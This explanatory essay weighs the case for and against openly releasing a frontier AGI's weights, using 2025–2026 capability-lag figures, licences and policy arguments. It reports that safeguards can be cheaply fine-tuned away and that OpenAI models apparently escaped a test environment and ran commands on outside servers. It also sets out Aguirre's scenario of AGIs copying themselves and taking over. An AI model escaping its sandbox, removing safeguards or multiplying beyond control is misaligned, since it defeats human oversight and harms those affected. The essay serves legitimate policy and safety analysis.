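# Releasing a frontier AGI openly: effects on the world, whether it could be undone, and the comparison with the internet

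## What it means to release an AGI openly

Releasing an AI model openly means publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and change it. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* traces the practice back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. As of late 2026, the strongest open models are only months behind the best commercial services. Nobody has yet openly released an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can act on its own and do most tasks about as well as a human expert. AI companies, governments and researchers disagree about what would happen if somebody did. Most of their evidence concerns the open models of 2025 and 2026, and they also disagree about how much of it would apply to a more capable system.

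### Weights and services

A language model is a long calculation that turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Later stages of training adjust them further until it follows instructions and solves problems. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, organic chemistry or Python is stored in the weights.

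A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, in a file that can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The biggest open models are now larger. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the newest model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, has 3 trillion. A file this big is awkward to store but easy to copy, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

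Most people who use AI never handle the model file. They type into an app, which sends the text to the developer's data centre, where the developer runs the model and sends back an answer. Programmers do the same through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests automatically. Since every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can log it, filter it, refuse it, charge for it or close the account. The developer can also withdraw the model. AI Central gives the example of Anthropic retiring two Claude models from its API, after which every application built on them had to move to another model or break. Governments can also force a withdrawal. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) mentions a US Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

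A downloaded model has none of those controls unless the person running it adds them. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2 in mid-2026, shortly after the Chinese company Z.ai published the model's weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and tested their own copy on cloud servers with high-end graphics chips. They used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory it needs, and confirmed that they could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Because their questions never went to Z.ai, the company could not watch the tests or stop them.

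Running a large open model doesn't always require a data centre. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-weight model running on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. This works because the model uses only about 42 billion of its weights for any one piece of text, although the computers must hold all of them in memory. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, considers the much larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, impractical to run locally, so its users would need to rent servers.

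Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, at a small fraction of the original cost. One popular method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which AI Central says takes hours on a single high-end chip. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it the hospital's terminology, while someone else might do so to remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with serious harm. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to publicly known trick prompts, but noted that anyone who hosts a model can get around its safeguards, however well it resists prompting.

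After an open release, the developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse back to anyone, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework also describes open release as irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

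### Degrees of openness

AI models differ in how open they are. Outsiders can use closed models such as Claude and GPT only through a service. Other models have downloadable weights but a licence that restricts their use, such as Muse Spark Open, which has limits on commercial use. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5 have downloadable weights and permissive licences that allow nearly any use. The most open models come from a few developers who also publish the training data and training code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, includes OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI, in this category. He ranks the chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron models as less open because NVIDIA releases much of the data but not all of it.

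It is unclear how much force the licences have. RedMonk points out that courts have not settled whether copyright applies to model weights, and if it does not, licences that rely on copyright have no legal basis. Even an enforceable licence mainly restrains people who worry about being sued.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must provide the weights, the code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Very little of what people call open source AI meets this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes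 the required information about training data.

James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that a company that publishes a model's weights but withholds the data and training code lets people run the model without letting them see how it was made: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." This prevents whole lines of research, he says. Outsiders cannot, for instance, study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly that data represents different populations.

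Publishing an AGI's weights is enough to make the system available to everyone, with whatever good or harm follows, so Tse and colleagues count it as an open release by itself. The data and code affect whether outsiders could rebuild the system or find out why it behaves as it does, so anyone who favours release because it allows public scrutiny should want those published too.

### What counts as an AGI

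There is no agreed threshold for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a higher bar than doing most tasks about as well as an expert. Other people would require an AGI to do physical work, or to learn a new job over months the way an employee does.

Part of the trouble is that AI ability is so uneven that two people can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a system is an AGI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, calls this ability "jagged" because leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The weak spots also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, records that the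 best score on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

Whether to release an AGI openly is no longer a remote question, and the clearest sign of this comes from software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Mozilla gives that length as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since surpassed several times. Current agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task step by step, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software is a favourable case because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and a 50% success rate is far from reliable. Still, a system that does a day's skilled work unattended is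 close enough to the definition of AGI that a developer could have to decide within its normal planning horizon whether to release an AGI's weights.

### Where open models stand in late 2026

Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot publishes the Kimi models, Z.ai the GLM models, Alibaba the Qwen models, and DeepSeek the models that carry its name. A RedMonk survey in September 2026 found only rare exceptions among the largest and best-performing models, but a few more came out that autumn. In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (another word for weights here) (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Meta released a large American model the same month, and Amazon released another at the start of December.

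How far open models are behind the frontier (the level of the most capable models at a given time) is usually expressed as a capability lag. This is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open model matching it. Epoch AI computes the lag from an index that combines many tests. CAISI has its own index, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier result from it. The newest figure is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

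| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open models, on average | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks, from METR data | 4.4 months |
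| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Some of the spread depends on when the lag is measured, because it grows daily until a better open model is released, and then drops. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released.

The choice of tests probably matters more. GLM-5.2 and the best closed models all score close to 100% on public high-school mathematics contests, so those tests barely distinguish them. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored about 42%, compared with 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, using a software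 test that could not have leaked into training data, put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6. This evidence covers only one model and comes from one evaluator, but it suggests that lags computed mainly from public tests are too short.

Another reason to read these figures as minimums is that Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

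A lag of a few months can mean a sizeable difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). The same analysis finds that open models are doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it lasted. It seems early to count on that, because the gap widened slightly over the winter in Epoch AI's averages. The lag can also vary by ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute put open models four to seven months behind on cyber ability.

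An AGI could become open in two ways. The developer that builds the first one could publish its weights, or it could keep the model closed and an open-weight developer could match it somewhat later, within a year if the lag stayed close to what it is now. The lag could grow if the company with the AGI used it to speed up its own research, and the companies that publish weights today could stop.

Meta stopped releasing open weights for a while. It had been the Western company most closely associated with them, from the first LLaMA in February 2023 through Llama 3.1 in July 2024, which by Raschka's count launched 71 days behind the frontier. On 8 April 2026, it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Quartz (2026) called this a departure and reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. Meta did so on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which it described as the most capable US open-weight model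 so far. Amazon's Ergo took over that description within seven weeks. None of these changes affected the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

### What open release is not

Cheap or free access to a closed service can look like openness. When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark, it put the model into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where an enormous number of people could use it and not one of them could run it. The confusion goes the other way as well, since plenty of people use open models through hosting companies and have much the same experience as a Claude customer. The difference appears when a provider refuses a request or shuts down. With an open model the user can go to another host, or run a copy. (A rival can learn something from a closed service by training its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, but the original weights stay where they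 were.)

A thief who copies the weights can do everything a downloader can, but has good reason to keep them private, so the capability passes to one more government or criminal group rather than to the public. A leak onto the open internet, like a release, makes the weights available to anyone. This happened to the first LLaMA, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers, when somebody posted the files publicly. However, a leaked AGI might not have gone through the preparation that can precede a release. Before publishing Muse Spark Open, for example, Meta gave it additional safety training and checked it against the company's risk thresholds.

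Publishing methods means describing how to build the system. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out in a research paper, and Landay counts it among several advances that spread because other laboratories could study them and build on them. But a reader of such a paper still needs the data, chips and money to train a model, so publishing methods helps the few organisations that could nearly have built the system themselves. Publishing the weights lets everyone else use the model without having to train it.

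People hold three broad positions on whether a developer should publish the weights of an AGI. Some would release them because they think such a useful capability should not belong to a few companies and states, and that outsiders need the weights to study the system and defend themselves. Others would keep the weights closed because nobody could recall the model once it was released, or stop people from removing its safeguards. A third group would decide case by case, testing how much more harm each model would enable people to do than they already can, and withholding it until defences are ready.

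## The case for releasing it

Many people who defend open models stop short of saying that somebody should publish the weights of an AGI. Reflection AI, an American startup, comes close. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, it announced that it had raised $2 billion to build open models at the frontier. Elsewhere, it presents openness as the way to keep the power of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, from being "captured by a few". The idea predates today's models. OpenAI now keeps its best models closed, but when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced it in 2015, Altman wanted AI "made freely available to everyone", according to an interview that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

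Put together from its various supporters, the argument goes like this:

1. A company or government that alone controlled an AGI would have power that nobody else could check.
2. If everybody had the AGI, people and institutions would check one another.
3. Outsiders who can run and examine the system will find faults that its developer missed.
4. Attackers will get hold of powerful AI whatever the law says, so defenders need tools that are just as good.
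5. People who have the weights can adapt the AGI to needs that a few large companies would never bother with.

So a developer that builds an AGI should publish its weights.

### Unchecked power

Jeremy Howard's essay against licensing AI development, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), contains an early and full version of premise 1. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer, since nobody can build a computer that does everything except send blackmail threats. He argues that if regulators insist on a guarantee of safety, developers can only withhold the model itself from the public and offer a narrow service instead.

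Some people would still have the whole model, including its developer's staff, anyone rich enough to train another, and anyone willing to steal the file. They could fine-tune the model, study its insides and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everybody else would grow. Howard thinks such groups could become more powerful than any state. He would rather regulate what people do with AI, especially in high-risk settings such as medicine, and leave development alone.

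Howard applies this argument only to a world in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalled before then, he writes, licensing would be a shame but tolerable. His essay is therefore more relevant to AGI than much of the later writing on open models.

Some of Howard's argument is out of date. He thought there was time to learn, and cited an estimate that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. He also put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford, and concluded that restrictions were futile. The technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski puts the cost in the billions in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). At that cost, fewer organisations can train a leading model, which supports Howard's worry about power but also makes restrictions easier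 to enforce.

The argument about theft also has a problem. Howard says stolen weights would end up with governments, organised crime and everyone who visits the right darknet site. If copies spread that far, the company would lose its monopoly, and mainly law-abiding people would be left out. That would still be a bad result, but it wouldn't be rule by a few firms.

Two episodes in 2026 made the worry about power more concrete. Anthropic drew criticism for a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. The company reversed the policy, but Konwinski objects that it had assumed the decision was its to make. Then in June, a Commerce Department order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all users (Fortune, 2026).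 Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Neither the company nor the government could have degraded or shut off copies that users had already downloaded.

### The burden of proof

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce, and they should give less weight to low-confidence estimates of catastrophe. If governments are more restrictive, he expects a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work with AI that they can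 only rent.

Brooks concedes that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones, that users can sometimes remove a model's refusals very easily, and that a release may be impossible to withdraw. He would also accept mandatory outside evaluation before release.

When Brooks wrote in August 2025, he could say that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. It is hard to see how that could be true of an AGI, which by definition could do most of an expert attacker's job. So even under his rule, whether to release one would depend on what the evaluators found and how well other defences worked.

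### The July 2026 letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the AI industry's broadest statement of support for open models. Nvidia's copy lists the original 25 signers, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The list had grown to 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and later reached about 270. Google, Amazon and OpenAI joined, but Anthropic did not.

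The signers compare open models to open-source software. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

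The signers want organisations to match the model to the job, keeping frontier-scale capability for "genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models everywhere else. They don't call for the release of an AGI or say whether any capability would be too dangerous to publish. In a separate statement, Anthropic supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls that statement ambiguous and notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

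The letter also doesn't commit its signers to anything, which may be why companies that sell mostly closed models were willing to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when there are more models to run. The letter's arguments may still be right, but 270 signatures are weak evidence that an AGI would be safe to publish.

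Nvidia went a little further three days after the letter, when it launched an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia argues that defenders need open models at the frontier, although it adds that the world also needs closed models.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out premise 2 at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everybody had such a lawyer, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better representation. He applies the same reasoning to competition between businesses and to cybersecurity. He argues that one person with a superintelligence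 could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, together they would make every system more secure.

Zuckerberg thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, so he believes safety has to come from many AI agents that work for different people and compete with and check each other. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

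Zuckerberg promises wide access to Meta's tools, but not publication of the weights. Everyone would get "free or affordable access", and an auction would set the price for people who want more computing power. He does say that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta said the same day it was opening a model called Muse Glimmer, and Muse Spark Open followed in October. But Meta's board is to approve the safety criteria for releases, and nothing in the essay would stop the board from holding back an AGI. Zuckerberg had also qualified his support for open source in 2024, when, according to Fortune (2025), he called it "necessary for a positive AI future" but said on a podcast that it might not be safe after a significant change in capabilities.

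Much of Zuckerberg's argument requires only that people have access to the model. A litigant whose AI lawyer runs in Meta's data centre is as well represented as one whose lawyer runs at home. But access gives users no power over Meta. Even with the private mode Zuckerberg promises, in which Meta couldn't see users' information, the company could still raise the price, change how the model behaves or obey an order to switch it off. Competition between several laboratories, which he also favours, would reduce these risks. Only people who hold the weights avoid them entirely, and they still need computers to run the model.

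His plans for security also fit a service better than an open release. He expects police and armed forces to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. That requires somebody to withhold the more advanced models from the public. On biological and chemical weapons, he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and says the strategy should change if harmful cases begin to appear. A company that runs an AGI as a service could change it after the first attack, but couldn't change copies that people had already downloaded.

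Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that society can't correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. The lawyer example makes this easy to miss because two lawyers offset each other by arguing opposite sides of the same case in front of a judge. Someone who releases a pathogen faces no such opponent, and other people's AGIs help only if they can produce a defence in time.

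### Which premises need an AGI

The conclusion follows from the five premises only if nothing short of publishing the weights would bring these benefits and if the benefits would outweigh the harm.

Premise 5, about neglected needs, mostly supports releasing weaker models. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, none of which required an AGI. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026), the computer scientist David Siegel argues that governments should fund open AI, but he thinks much of what the world needs "probably does not require the absolute frontier". Some uses require a small model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a rescue drone, which has to run its model on board because a distant data centre would respond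 too slowly. An AGI with trillions of weights wouldn't fit on the drone. Scientific research is the most likely exception, since a small laboratory working on a rare disease might want the most capable system it could get.

Premise 4 supports giving defenders whatever the attackers have. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that when an AI agent broke into the company's systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. That model was good enough, although it was about six months behind the frontier. If nobody had published an AGI, most attackers wouldn't have one, so a release could create the need that premise 4 describes. The premise is much stronger once an AGI has leaked or another developer has published one. Even then, developers can equip defenders without an open release. Platformer reports that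 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders first.

Researchers need the AGI itself to find its faults, because a weaker model may not have the same ones, but they could examine it without everybody else having a copy. Konwinski, who describes safety as "error correction", asks for a well-funded research commons with access to the best models, but explicitly not for "openness at all costs". Researchers can also learn less from weights than from a program's source code. Siegel calls weights "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain" when the developer withholds the training code and data. If an outsider finds a dangerous fault, nobody can make every user install the fix.

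Only the premises about power gain force as a system becomes more capable, since a monopoly on a mediocre chatbot poses little threat. They still don't settle whether to release an AGI openly. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher argues that no party should have "a monopoly on intelligence" and wants people to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, but doesn't call on anyone to publish an AGI.

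### What supporters answer

Supporters of release can answer that all these alternatives depend on somebody's permission. A research commons can study the best models only if their owners allow it, and a company that offers cheap access can stop offering it. Siegel has the same worry about today's open models. He calls their openness "a favor" because the developers make no promises about their next models. Howard would add that withholding an AGI from the public doesn't stop the people most likely to abuse it from getting it, since some of them may work for its developer. Even Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights, calls the other routes to a free society with AGI "fewer and harder".

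They also argue that weaker open models would not be enough. Brooks argues in AI Frontiers that if frontier AI becomes as necessary as its developers predict, people will need equally capable open alternatives. A small business using the previous year's best free model would still be at a disadvantage against competitors that have an AGI.

The strength of this answer depends largely on how long a monopoly would last. If open developers matched the first AGI within a year, as the recent capability lag suggests, keeping it closed would only delay when most people could have it, and the delay could be used to test the system and prepare defences. Reflection AI fears a "runaway dynamic" in which the few organisations with enough money, computers and talent lock everybody else out. In that case, even a short lead could become a permanent monopoly. Zuckerberg, in Meta's essay, describes an extreme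 version, where a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computers gains more power than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough data centres to keep up, which people who had only downloaded the weights could not do.

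## The case for keeping it closed

People who would keep an AGI closed also worry about unchecked power, but they think a release would put the system beyond anybody's control. Anthony Aguirre's *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) makes their case most fully. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He thinks releasing an AGI would be "one of the most irresponsible actions in history".

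### Aguirre's argument

Aguirre uses AGI to mean *autonomous* general intelligence, a system that works at expert level in many fields without supervision. Such a system could open a cryptocurrency wallet, send payments and rent servers to run more copies of itself. His argument doesn't apply to powerful tools that stay under human control.

A developer might publish an AGI's weights. Meta said in 2024 that it meant to do this, and DeepSeek said the same in 2025. Somebody might also steal or leak the weights, or a sufficiently capable AGI might copy itself to an outside server. Aguirre expects the copies to multiply in any of these cases, because the file would be easy to copy and extremely useful.

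Aguirre argues that some of those copies would sooner or later have no guardrails, because people would fine-tune them away. Removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees, and users made "uncensored" versions soon after each Llama release. Only one person has to want the restrictions gone, and Aguirre thinks somebody would remove them just for fun. He limits this claim to AI "that is anything like today's", so it would not hold if developers found safeguards that survived further training.

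An AGI without guardrails would help criminals, terrorists and hostile states catch up with governments. Aguirre compares releasing one to sending America's top experts on nuclear technology, virology and computer security to North Korea to share what they know. Defenders would have the AGI too, but he points out that the US and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists, so they would gain less than their enemies. That may be true of a defence ministry, but it isn't true of a hospital or a small water company, which may not have a single security specialist. The argument also depends on how soon North Korea could get an AGI some other way.

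Aguirre worries more about AGIs that stop obeying people altogether. He compares them to invasive species such as the cane toad and the kudzu vine, which spread through places with few defences against them. A released AGI could earn money, hire people, protect itself and multiply. In one scenario, AGIs gradually take over jobs, companies and government decisions without any single disaster, and by the time people want to change course, no human institution is able to. The systems would also be improving themselves, and he considers it "virtually inevitable" that they would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth.

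The claim that the AGIs' interests would diverge from ours is the boldest step in Aguirre's argument and the least supported. He infers it mainly from the fact that the interests of separate people and groups almost always diverge. But his case against release doesn't require near certainty, because a one-in-ten chance of permanently losing control would be enough for most people to oppose it.

Astral Codex Ten argues that a takeover by open models is less worrying because closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what people intended, they would have those six months to warn us and help us prepare. This is reasonable for the open models of 2026, but it wouldn't apply if the developer of the first AGI published it, because no closed model would be ahead of it. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert, who generally supports open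 models, welcomes those that trail the frontier by a few months but thinks publishing one that was alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

Aguirre thinks keeping an AGI closed is not enough, and that nobody should build one "until and unless it can definitely be kept under control". If a leak has the same effect as a release, keeping an AGI closed works only as long as the developer's security holds, and he expects that under current conditions an AGI would almost inevitably get out.

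In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models used several previously unknown software flaws to escape their test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's servers, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). This was apparently the break-in that Hugging Face's staff analysed with GLM-5.2. Escaping a test environment is different from carrying off the weights, but a company that can't prevent such an escape gives little assurance that it can keep its weights secure.

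### The virus comparison

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, grants that open models may so far have helped safety more than they have harmed it, because academics can study them. But he asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and says that anyone who thinks the answer is obviously no should think twice about publishing an AGI.

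Critics reply, reasonably, that anyone can already download the smallpox genome from a US government database. According to The Scientist's *Researchers*, three smallpox specialists, led by Inger Damon of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, acknowledged that the published genomes are more worrying now that laboratories can synthesise DNA. They responded by calling for more vaccine research.

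The reply shows that governments tolerate the publication of at least one very dangerous sequence, but not that they are right to. Some people who know about the smallpox genome think publishing it was a mistake. If it was harmless, the likely reason is that a sequence is only a set of instructions. An attacker would also need to make the DNA, turn it into live virus, grow enough of it and spread it, all without getting caught or infected. To apply the reply to an AGI, critics must show that those steps would still be hard once everybody had one. Bengio must show that the AGI would provide the means to carry them out, or that it could do comparable harm without them.

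*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks modelled on building a virus from a known sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

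People who had the models got further in nearly every procedure. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The result was very different for computer-based work, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. Models seem to have given people much of the knowledge they lacked, but little of the manual skill.

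An expert-level AGI would make far fewer of the mistakes that models made in the laboratory trial, where they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. It could also notice a novice's mistakes from photographs and explain how to fix them. It still wouldn't have hands, a laboratory or a supply of DNA, although if Aguirre is right that it could hire people and make payments, it might obtain some of these. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the risk depends on whom AI helps most. A lone attacker with no training would still have a lot to overcome, but a biologist who has a laboratory and lacks one specialism might need only the AGI.

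The smallpox reply also applies only to biology. Breaking into a computer network doesn't require a laboratory, and an AGI that could write the attack could usually carry it out as well, so for cyberattacks the weights are closer to a weapon than to instructions for making one.

Biologists are moving some way towards Bengio's view. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, endorsed controls on data that could help AI contribute to bioweapons. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of restriction. The vast majority of biological data would stay completely open, and the strictest rules would cover data on what makes variants of pandemic viruses spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity. They focus on restricting new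 data before AI developers can get hold of it. Their proposal also offers some support for open models, since they say that controlling this data would make it less worrying to release biological models openly.

Publishing the sequence of a deadly virus helps a fairly small number of researchers, while an AGI could do most kinds of expert work for anyone. Someone could therefore oppose publishing the sequence but support releasing an AGI, even if the AGI could do as much harm. Bengio must also argue that the harm would outweigh the benefits, or that people could get most of the benefits from a closed service.

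### "Effectively ungovernable"

In July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball drew a lot of attention by calling open-weight models "effectively ungovernable". Ball had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and had recently joined OpenAI to lead a new team on frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

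The AI blogger Zvi reproduces the full post in *On Kimi K3*. Ball was puzzled that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, are so enthusiastic about open weights. He suspected they like the "cloak of ungovernability" that open-weight models create over AI as a whole. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) presents this as Ball's explanation for why Chinese companies publish their models. But Ball gave other reasons for that, including that few people would pay for a Chinese model that was behind the frontier.

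Ball was also much less worried about Kimi K3 than the word "ungovernable" suggests. He said he "might be fine" with open models at its level of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. He thought such models probably increased the danger slightly, but too little for people to notice, and that some later model would make a noticeable difference. In a follow-up, he wrote that frontier models weren't yet too dangerous to national security to release openly, but that they were approaching that point unless there was a major breakthrough in safety.

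Others disagree about where that point is. Zvi estimated a 10% chance that we would regret the release of Kimi K3 and about a 2% chance that it was a rather serious mistake, and thought releasing Anthropic's Mythos would be far worse. Lambert thought that even an open Mythos would have done relatively minor damage at the time. These are personal judgements, and they differ on models that already exist. But all three people expect stronger models to carry more risk, and an AGI would be much more capable than Kimi K3.

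Ball's critics pointed to his employer, OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in keeping frontier AI closed. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". But Ball had written in 2024, before he joined OpenAI, that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to open-source and that this would be "a sad day".

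Stout wrote a long rebuttal of Ball, but he supplies some of the best evidence that published weights are hard to govern. He explains that putting a Chinese lab on the US export blacklist wouldn't stop an American from downloading its model, and that a ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials. He concludes that governments should police access to closed models instead, because the companies that run them can see accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of use. That could help stop a rival from copying a closed model through its API, but it wouldn't help with someone running a downloaded AGI on their own computers.

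### Who controls a closed AGI

Keeping an AGI closed leaves it under the control of the company that built it and any government that can give that company orders. Stout warns that banning open models would give a few American firms a "legally protected moat". According to the July 2026 industry letter, which Willison quotes, closed models can also be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

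Aguirre's unusual answer is that nobody would keep the power. In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, he argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will increasingly "absorb power" instead of granting it, so a company or country that won the race to AGI would lose control to its own system (the passage is quoted in the newsletter Import AI). This is a reason for companies not to race, but it does little to reassure someone who thinks a company might control its AGI, because the company would then have all the power that the objection is about.

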